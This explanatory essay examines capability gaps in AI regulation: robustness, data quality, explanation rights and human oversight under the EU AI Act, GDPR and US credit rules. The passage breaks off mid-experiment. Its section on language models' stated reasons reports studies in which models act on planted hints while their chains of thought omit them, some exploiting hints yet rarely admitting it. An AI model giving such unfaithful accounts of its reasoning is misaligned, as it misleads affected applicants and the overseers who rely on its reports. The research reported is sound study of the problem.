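# AI regulations that presuppose technical capabilities nobody yet has

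## What it means for a law to presuppose a technical capability

Some laws on artificial intelligence require companies to do things that no known method can reliably do. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), one of the first comprehensive statutes on the technology, contains several such duties. Article 15 requires an AI system that helps decide who gets a job or a loan to be resilient against outsiders who try to change its outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Attackers can do this by feeding the system an adversarial input, which they have altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the system makes a mistake. In a 2024 post on the Act, the Cambridge computer scientist Bill Marino listed these attacks among the threats that researchers could not defend against after a decade of study. Engineers can make a system harder to fool, but they cannot show that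 a large one has no such weakness left.

A capability gap is the distance between what a legal duty requires and what any known method can reliably do or show. Such gaps exist in rules on explaining automated decisions, marking AI-generated content and removing personal data from models. A company that faces one may break the law whatever it does, and the people the law is meant to protect may get less than it requires.

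### How models learn, and how the AI Act sorts them

Most of these gaps come from how developers build modern AI. A conventional program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote, so when it refuses a loan, an engineer can find the line responsible. A neural network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. During training, software runs an example through the calculation, compares the result with the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and then repeats the process with the next example. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of a text. Further rounds of training turn it into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. The AI Act's first draft, which the Council of the European Union circulated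 for comment in 2021, defined training data as data for "fitting its learnable parameters, including the weights of a neural network".

The developer chooses the data, the structure of the network and the measure of error, and the model's behaviour results from fitting it to the data. The aim is generalisation, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Developers still pursue it partly by trial and error, and none of the usual techniques guarantees it, as Liza explained in *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act* in 2022. A developer therefore learns what a model does mainly by testing it, and a test covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. A rule that a system must never do a certain thing applies to every possible input, but the developer has evidence only from the sample tested.

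Some of the AI Act's duties depend on how AI is used, and others apply to models. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses into four levels of risk, and the final Act follows that scheme. It bans some practices outright. High-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education or credit scoring, carry the heaviest duties. Articles 8 to 15 set these out, and they include data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and security. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mostly have to disclose what they are, and minimal-risk systems face almost no duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can serve many tasks. If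 training one took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, test it with simulated attacks and report serious incidents.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

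### Four kinds of gap

A duty can be out of reach for quite different reasons, and the reason determines what would help.

Some capabilities are impossible in principle. No research programme will produce a model guaranteed to be right about every case it might be given, because two populations can match on every record in a finite data set and still differ on the next applicant. Better data and methods lower the error rate, but they cannot guarantee that the model will never be wrong. A law that required such a guarantee would have to be changed before anyone could comply with it.

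Other abilities are possible as far as anyone can tell, but nobody has invented them. Logic does not rule out a faithful account of why a language model gave a certain answer. Marino's complaint in 2024 was only that the best explanation tools did not work yet for such models. Research can close a gap of this kind, so any claim that the ability is missing needs a date. It is easy to confuse what is uninvented with what is impossible. Liza calls it impossible to say exactly how much data an AI system needs, but argues only that statistics and learning theory have not advanced far enough, which does not prove that the missing theory cannot exist.

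In other cases a company can do what the law requires, but nobody else can confirm it. Suppose a firm builds a credit-scoring tool on another company's closed model, which it can reach only over the internet. The firm is responsible for the accuracy of the whole system and the quality of the data behind it, but it cannot inspect the model or the data. Marino asked how the firm could verify any assurances the supplier sends. Two years later, Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, still counted verification without direct access as an open problem, though several groups are working on it. One approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets the supplier prove a statement about a model without revealing the model. Verification matters because, according to the article *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, a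 requirement does not protect people effectively if nobody can check it.

Finally, it may be possible to meet one legal requirement only by compromising another. An explanation that shows the training examples behind a decision may expose other people's data and help attackers trick the system. During the negotiations on the AI Act, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2022) acknowledged that accuracy can conflict with robustness, and privacy with fairness. Legislators can settle some of these conflicts by deciding which duty takes priority. For example, to find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group, a provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and the Digital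 Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems.

### Duty of result and duty of effort

How much a capability gap matters depends on what the company owes. Under a duty of result, the company is in breach whenever the required outcome does not occur, as a courier is when an accepted parcel is not delivered. Under a duty of effort, the company complies by taking reasonable measures, even if the outcome does not occur, as a doctor does by giving competent treatment that fails to cure the patient.

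If a provider must ensure that no adversarial input ever succeeds, a single successful attack proves a breach. Nobody knows how to exclude all such attacks, so every provider carries that liability from the first day of sale. If the provider owes only effort, the same ignorance creates little liability. The provider installs the defences that exist and tests them, and after a successful attack the dispute is about whether those defences were good enough. Article 15 is closer to a duty of effort, because it requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. Under such a duty, more of the risk falls on the applicant whom the manipulated system turned down.

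Legislators sometimes move a duty from one type towards the other. Recital 8 of the Digital Omnibus describes the AI Act's old Article 4 as an obligation to "ensure" that staff understand AI, reports that so stringent a duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones, and replaces it with an obligation to take measures that support such understanding. (The old article already contained the words "to their best extent", so the change was smaller than the recital makes it sound.)

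Other provisions mix the two types in one sentence. The same amendment prohibits providers from marketing an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" this. That wording includes both an effort (reasonable safeguards) and a result (reliable prevention). Recital 12 is closer to requiring effort, since it accepts state-of-the-art safeguards that demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

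### A test in four questions

Four questions are enough to find out whether a provision contains a capability gap and how serious the gap is:

1. What must be true of the world for someone to comply?
2. Who can bring that about today?
3. How would a regulator check?
4. What happens if nobody can comply?

Article 10(3) of the AI Act, which covers the data behind high-risk systems, is a convenient case to test them on because its wording changed during the negotiations. The Commission's draft of April 2021 required that data sets "shall be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The national governments, negotiating in the Council, ran out of time to revise the article in their first compromise that November, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). The next instalment, in January 2022, added "to the best extent possible", and its cover note gave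 the reason that data sets "can never be completely free of errors". The version now in law, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, keeps those words. It softens the requirement further by requiring only that data sets be "sufficiently" representative and by tying their quality to the system's intended purpose.

Under the 2021 draft, compliance required a data set in which every entry was right and nothing relevant was missing. A bank's repayment records, for example, could fail on both counts. Clerks may have mistyped some incomes, some of the missed payments may have been the bank's own mistakes, and no records show how the people it turned away would have repaid a loan. For text and images without human labels, Liza adds, it is not even clear what would count as an error. Liza quotes a researcher named Fiazza as saying that "it is not presently known how to fulfill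 the bill." Fiazza's example was medical robotics, where a complete data set would have to account for rare events, anatomical variants and rare diseases. A regulator could have proved a breach by finding one wrong entry, but no provider could ever have proved compliance. With everybody in breach, enforcement would have depended on whom the authorities chose to pursue. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Paul and Nandy, 2026, *Governance-as-Code*).

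The final text instead requires a provider to have done what it could about the errors and omissions that matter for the system's purpose. In a credit file, a false record of default matters, though a misspelt street name may not. Many providers can meet this requirement. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* lists established techniques for measuring how often human annotators agree, for finding outliers and probable mislabels, and for correcting an imbalance between groups when the data record group membership. A provider that has used these techniques well and still has errors in its data is not in breach because of those errors.

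The regulator has a harder task, because it has to decide what the best possible extent was, and the same article observes that measures of data quality have not yet been linked to real outcomes. For example, a regulator might know how often the people who labelled a set of traffic images disagreed with each other, but not how that affects the safety of a car trained on those images. The 2022 amendment removed a requirement that was impossible to meet, but compliance with the new one is still hard to verify.

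### From single complaints to surveys

Fiazza and Liza were writing about one article of one draft. Other researchers then looked across many rules at once.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined four proposals that dominated the American debate at the time: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each, they asked whether engineers agree on the technical solutions it needs and whether the government has the institutions to run it. They found that disclosure rules may require information that nobody can collect. Registration needs a criterion for which models must register, and the available criteria may not track risk. A licensing authority would have to set standards for a model without knowing what people will use it for, and the licence might shield established companies from competitors. Guha and colleagues judged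 auditing effective but expensive, and limited by the difficulty of finding uniform criteria that auditors can apply.

They generally concluded that each of the four can miss the harm it is aimed at or conflict with other values. Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), still recommended requiring adverse event reports and third-party audits under government oversight, so that officials learn what the risks are before imposing heavy rules. Some of the article has aged. Its doubt that chatbots offered would-be makers of bioweapons much more than Wikipedia did was a judgement about the models of 2023.

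In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared passages from policy documents with research on the tools each passage would need. The documents were the AI Act, two American documents (the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and President Biden's executive order on AI) and two Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. They grouped the results under data, computing power, models and output. On data, they found no agreed technical definition of fairness and no robust way to stop language models from revealing personal information under attack. On computing power, they found that developers can report large training runs, but governments had no method to detect unreported ones. Tests of models did not exist for many of the risks named in the documents, and where tests did exist, nobody could be sure that they measured the right thing. Users could also get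 around the safeguards meant to keep output within set values.

The comparison is broad, but it mixes texts of very different legal force. The Blueprint was not binding, President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the AI Act's passage on bias is a recital, which explains the law without imposing a duty. Reuel and colleagues quote the Blueprint's line "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems". Engineers cannot deliver that protection, but no company could breach the line because it imposed no legal duty. Their paper is therefore better evidence of what policymakers assumed about technology than of what companies are legally required to do.

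Later work stays closer to binding text. Paul and Nandy asked whether an engineering team could implement each requirement in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, as written, for a system built on a language model. They found seven gaps, which they attributed to the drafters having in mind systems that predict a score or a category, give the same answer to the same input, and have a limited range of outputs. In one of their examples, a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness looks up documents before it answers. After its operator updates the documents, the rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%. The Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", and none follows because the model's weights have not changed.

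Paul and Nandy also show that some gaps are thresholds the Act doesn't set. They turned the Act's requirements into 43 automatic pass-or-fail checks. Some only confirm that something exists, such as the model supplier's summary of its training data. Where the Act's standard is vague and a check needs a threshold, somebody must declare the number and justify it. In two company deployments, the checks found everything that a manual expert audit had found, but this doesn't show whether a regulator would accept the thresholds.

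### Impossible duties that nobody imposed

There is a good case that many alleged impossibilities come from reading a duty too strictly. An earlier version of Paul and Nandy's work treated the AI Act as if it required documentation for every item in a language model's training data, which would be infeasible for a trillion words or so. They have since corrected this, noting that Article 11 requires a general description and that the company behind the underlying model must publish a summary. Liza's argument about data quantity makes the same mistake by treating the draft's requirement to assess how much data a system needs as a demand for the exact amount.

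Readings of a provision can also persist after its text has changed. In 2024 Marino still listed the removal of errors from data sets as an arguably unattainable requirement, citing criticism from 2021 and 2022, although the final wording included the qualifier by then. Marino and Lane, in 2026, paraphrase the same provision as requiring data "reasonably free from errors". The European Commission's page on Article 10 opens with a summary, expressly without legal force, that omits the qualifier and gives the requirement as "free of errors".

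The structure of the Act supports the lenient reading. Article 8 says providers must meet all the high-risk requirements taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", roughly the best practice that experts recognise at the time. The Council moved that phrase to Article 8 in January 2022 because it applies to every requirement that follows. On this view, a provider that matches the best recognised practice complies, and for most of the gaps the remaining question is whether the provider was diligent.

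That answers the objection that nobody can comply, at least for the high-risk duties. It helps the regulator much less, who still has to tell good practice from poor practice and may have no reliable measure of either. Having to take the state of the art into account also doesn't quite mean that a provider owes nothing beyond it. No court has had to decide whether the phrase limits what a provider owes, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

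## Explaining why a system made a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains an older duty to explain automated decisions. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, this duty has already come before the courts. When a computer alone takes a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 15(1)(h) gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading judgment on what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

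The case began when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her as a poor risk. The agency sent CK a score that indicated very good credit and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but it cited trade secrets and would not say more. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this broke the law. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, and when CK challenged that, another court asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value of each factor, and a year's worth of other scores so that CK could check the agency's explanation.

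The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet that standard. The complexity of the processing does not excuse a company from explaining it. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

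This is close to a duty of result, and it applies to a neural network as much as to a simple formula. However, nothing in the judgment suggests that Dun & Bradstreet lacked the technical ability to work out how it had reached the score.

### Three kinds of explanation

A general explanation describes what data a system uses, what it predicts and how often it is right. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a particular decision, and a causal explanation describes what produced that decision. The three can differ for the same decision. For example, a lender's system might usually give most weight to income but reject one applicant because of an old default. A guarantor might have been enough to get that loan approved.

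The Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" points to a causal explanation. But under the judgment, the national court may also accept a counterfactual explanation for a credit profile, telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is much easier to produce. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the agency's account was true, but the Court of Justice's answer does not require this.

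The AI Act has two provisions on explaining decisions. Article 13, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, covers what a provider tells a deployer, and a general explanation of the system would satisfy most of it. High-risk systems must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system cannot do this does not breach that requirement.

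Under Article 86, someone whom a deployer has turned down on the basis of a high-risk system's output has the right to ask what role the system played and what "the main elements of the decision" were, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. This seems to require at least a rough causal explanation. The article applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, so it matters most when a person makes the decision with a system's help and the GDPR right does not apply. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for consumers to challenge the decision effectively.

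The right in Article 86 will probably have no practical effect until December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the amending law left Article 86 to apply from August 2026 but postponed Article 13 for uses such as hiring and credit until 2 December 2027. The law also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and it generally exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly.

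In the United States the duty is narrower and much older. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. This requires a causal explanation, but the lender can write "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

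In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for their decisions even when they rely on complex algorithms. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explains that, under the circular, a lender breaks the law by using a model if it cannot state those reasons, and that the circular gave no guidance on how to comply. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons did not accurately fit the decision.

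The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal removed an official interpretation but left the statute, the regulation and the commentary in place. Regulation B itself changed in July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) affects the duty to give reasons. They concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

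### How software picks out a reason

Lenders that use complicated models often rely on feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. A common version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among a team's members. When the method is applied to a credit score, the facts about the applicant take the place of the team members.

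The calculation starts from an average applicant and replaces the average facts with the real applicant's facts, one at a time. Each replacement moves the score up or down. The size of a move can depend on which facts are already in place, so the method repeats the exercise for every possible order and takes the average. For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

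The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values drawn from other applicants. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The results for all the features add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. With 30 features, the sum for each one covers more than 500 million sets, so software usually estimates it from a sample.

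The averaging matters when features interact. Suppose a model deducts 20 points from applicants who have both a short credit history and a nearly full credit card, and deducts nothing from those with only one of the two. The Shapley method starts with an applicant who has neither and adds the features one at a time. If the short history is added first, the score doesn't change, and adding the full card then lowers it by 20 points. In the opposite order, adding the history lowers it by 20. The method therefore assigns 10 points to each feature, although removing either one would cancel the whole penalty. The equal split comes from the method, because the model contains only a rule about the combination.

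Counterfactual software takes a rejected applicant's record x and searches for the closest record x′ that the model would approve. It minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t, where f is the model's score and t is the pass mark. The differences between the two records are the explanation, for example "you would have been approved if your income had been €5,000 higher". Someone has to decide which facts the search may change and how to measure distance, since a year of credit history and €1,000 of income have no common unit. The method requires the ability to rerun the model, but not access to its internals.

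### One refusal, two principal reasons

The two methods can give different results even for a model simple enough to work through on paper. A scorecard might add up points for three factors and approve everyone who reaches 200. It gives 20 points for each year of credit history, 1 point for each per cent of the card limit that is unused, and 2 points for each €1,000 of income. An applicant has two years of history, has used 50% of the card limit and has an income of €40,000.

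| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Difference | Average, applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 40 | 100 | −60 | 55 | −15 |
| Card balance | 50 | 80 | −30 | 75 | −25 |
| Income | 80 | 90 | −10 | 72 | +8 |
| Total | 170 | 270 | −100 | 202 | −32 |

The scorecard has no interactions, so each factor changes the score by the same amount regardless of the order in which factors are added. A factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average for all applicants. The values are −60 for credit history, −30 for the card and −10 for income, so the principal reason is the short credit history.

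The counterfactual search looks for 30 more points. The lender excludes credit history, because the applicant can do nothing about it except wait. That leaves cutting the card balance from 50% to 20% of the limit, or earning €15,000 more. If applicants typically differ by 30 percentage points in card use and by €10,000 in income, the first change is one typical difference and the second is one and a half. The search returns the card balance. (Had the lender allowed waiting, and if histories typically differ by three years, the search would have returned 18 more months of credit history instead.)

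Both answers are correct. The Shapley calculation compares the applicant with an average person, who is far above the pass mark, while the counterfactual search looks only for a way to reach the mark. The CFPB's commentary accepts two methods that can differ in the same way. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, which in this example means credit history, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed, which means the card balance. The commentary also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. A notice that listed two reasons would include both factors under either method, so the disagreement matters most when the lender gives only one.

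This scorecard is fully visible. The complete cause of the refusal is that 40, 50 and 80 add up to less than 200, but which of those numbers counts as the principal reason depends on the comparison chosen. A regulator can make that choice, though research cannot remove the need for it. The commentary does so by listing acceptable comparisons, but the European texts do not choose one.

### When a language model states its own reasons

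A language model can write out reasons for a recommendation, and many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. The model generates both the same way it generates any other text, rather than by recording its calculation, so either can omit the factor that determined the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what caused the output.

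The true cause of an output is usually unknown, so researchers plant one. In 2025 a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the team checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, as Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than the others. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the 2025 findings with a lower overall figure, under 20%.)

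Young then ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The test used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key, and comprised 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which are much lower. DeepSeek-R1, which was tested in both studies, scored 74.8% in Young's, nearly double its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. The results also depend on the grading method. Young's main figures come from a single AI judge, while a second method, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three AI judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For hints that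 cited a professor, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. A regulator setting a minimum faithfulness rate would first have to specify the hints and the grading method.

Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. If a bank based an applicant's refusal letter on the final answer alone, the letter would often leave out an influence acknowledged in the chain of thought.

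Whether a chain of thought records an influence also depends on how that influence reaches the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with cues about what a user prefers. In all 15, the chain of thought recorded a decision to act on the preference more often when the cue was explicit rather than implicit, and more often when it came in the user's message rather than from a software tool. If the same pattern holds for credit data, a lending assistant that fetches an applicant's file through a tool would be less likely to record the file's influence than one that receives the data in the user's message.

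*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a serious objection to these tests. It argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the hint might draw the model's attention to a consideration that the model then writes down and really uses. In that case, the rate at which models acknowledge hints would understate how much of their reasoning is genuine. But if an irrelevant remark in the file set off the reasoning that led to a refusal, a list of the later steps would still leave out the reason the applicant would want to challenge.

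Training can probably raise the rates. *CRoS* (2026) reports a method that improves both accuracy and faithfulness, and tests it by planting wrong hints in questions that the model otherwise answers correctly. But *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a 2024 finding that faithful reasoning is computationally hard to guarantee in general, and the legal duties concern individual decisions. A model that mentions the real influence in nine cases out of ten gives the tenth applicant a false account, and neither the applicant nor the bank can tell which case that is. (A chain of thought could still be useful for catching misconduct, where a monitor does not need every account to be complete.)

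### Looking for causes inside the model

Interpretability researchers look for the causes of a system's decision in its activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation down into features that researchers can label with concepts. In some cases, they can trace an answer through several intermediate steps and confirm them by altering a feature and observing how the output changes.

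It is hard to say how much of a model's behaviour researchers can trace. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Anthropic's researchers estimated that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The estimate is old for this field, and it applies only to prompts the researchers selected, not to the model's behaviour in general.

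A more recent test came close to what the law requires because it examined models' behaviour in ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to search for unexpected behaviour in responses to mostly real user prompts. The agent then looked for the cause by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour recurred in new responses. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had misled the model.

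Karvonen and colleagues then had another AI model predict which edits would change a behaviour. They gave it the original exchange, either alone or with the help of one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, explicitly identified the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

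The result is limited because the two models were fairly small and the test excluded methods that alter activations, since those could come close to running the experiment itself. Similar tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers deliberately trained a model to hide something. For ordinary behaviour, though, the test gives no evidence that a bank could use these tools to find the reasons for a refusal.

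The experiments worked better than the tools, and a full investigation cost about $1 to $2. Some of the causes they found would be hard to guess. In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the character loved being accepted instead, the story stayed a comedy. A bank could investigate a refusal by running the applicant's file again with one item changed, and after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a court might accept the result as an explanation. But an experiment can only confirm causes that somebody thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their agent's written explanations are probably partly wrong or miss important causes, and they treat only the measured effects of the edits as reliable.

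### Whether the gap is a choice

These difficulties may not matter for lending, where companies can use models that need no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use inherently interpretable models, such as scorecards and short decision trees, for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. She also argued that these simpler models are often about as accurate on well-structured data. If that is right, lenders can already meet the duty to give reasons. The duty rules out models whose decisions the lender cannot explain, and a lender that adopts one has created the problem itself. The CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular took essentially this position.

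The argument is convincing for ordinary consumer credit. Most of an application consists of numbers and categories, and Regulation B's commentary on selecting reasons is written for a system that scores each factor separately. A lender with a scorecard can meet the American duty today, and can also tell a European applicant which data it used and what would have changed the result. If an opaque model is more accurate, a lender that gives it up will refuse some people who would have repaid and lend to others who will not. This is a drawback of the policy, but the lender can still comply.

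The argument is weaker when one of the inputs is opaque. A scorecard might include a "spending risk" figure that a neural network has calculated from the text of an applicant's bank transactions. The scorecard would show exactly how many points the applicant lost because of this figure, but not what in the transactions produced it. Lenders also buy scores from other companies, as CK's phone company did. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that refuses someone because of overdue debts must say so, even if it also lists the key factors behind the applicant's credit score.

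Outside credit, an interpretable substitute may not exist. Article 86 also covers hiring and education, where systems may have to assess CVs or essays. An employer who replaced a language model with a scorecard for qualifications and years of experience could explain every rejection, but the scorecard would ignore most of what applicants had written. Having a person read the applications would avoid the technical problem, although people can also be wrong about their own reasons. The capability gap therefore remains for machine assessment of free text, and the employer can only choose whether to automate that assessment.

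Employers that automate CV screening often rent a closed model, so the main evidence they can produce themselves comes from counterfactual tests, in which they change details of a CV and run it again. These tests depend on record-keeping, because if the supplier has updated the model since the rejection, the employer is testing a different system from the one that rejected the applicant.

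## Human overseers who can understand and correct a system

An employer that cannot fully explain a CV-screening tool can still have a recruiter check its recommendations, and the AI Act relies heavily on such checks. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains. Like Article 13, both apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

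Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system from these rules. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission takes the view that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*.

### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14(4), which Osborne Clarke reproduces in full, lists five things that overseers must be "enabled" to do. A provider can supply tools for each, but each also depends on the overseer.

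| The overseer must be able to | What a provider can supply | What depends on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Test results, instructions, a monitoring display | Noticing a fault that nobody listed |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Warnings, training material | Staying sceptical of a system that is usually right |
| Interpret the output correctly | Confidence scores, explanations | Drawing the right conclusion from them |
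| Disregard, override or reverse an output | An override control | Recognising which outputs are wrong |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A stop button | Noticing in time that it needs stopping |

This requirement presupposes a human capability. Engineers can build and test an override button, but it helps an applicant only if the recruiter recognises that the applicant's score is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, makes that less likely. The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this tendency, but people can be aware of a bias and still have it. The limits of explanation methods also make it harder for overseers to interpret the output correctly.

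Software can detect only some of the outputs that overseers should disregard. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a questionnaire for recruitment tools, and one question is how overseers learn that they should disregard an output. A system that could reliably flag its own errors would hardly need an overseer, but the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, warned in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that automated systems often cannot assess the limits of their own capabilities.

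The article requires providers to enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate". This is closer to a duty of effort, and it does not make providers responsible for every mistake a reviewer misses. But the oversight must still be effective, and it is hard to see how a design could meet that standard if its reviewers predictably miss most errors.

### Green's review and the Commission's experiment

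*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) made the first systematic case against such duties. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers about particular risk-scoring tools. Twenty restricted decisions made by a computer alone, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches requires.

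Human overseers sometimes accept a system's mistakes and sometimes wrongly override it. Police officers in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

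Green also argued that oversight rules make it easier to adopt a bad system and then blame its operators. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before using it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The review does include evidence that some overseers can correct a system, as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

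The Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested the kind of professionals who would oversee AI systems under Article 14. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, presented in 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, run from June to August 2023. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had done.

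One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The remaining 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

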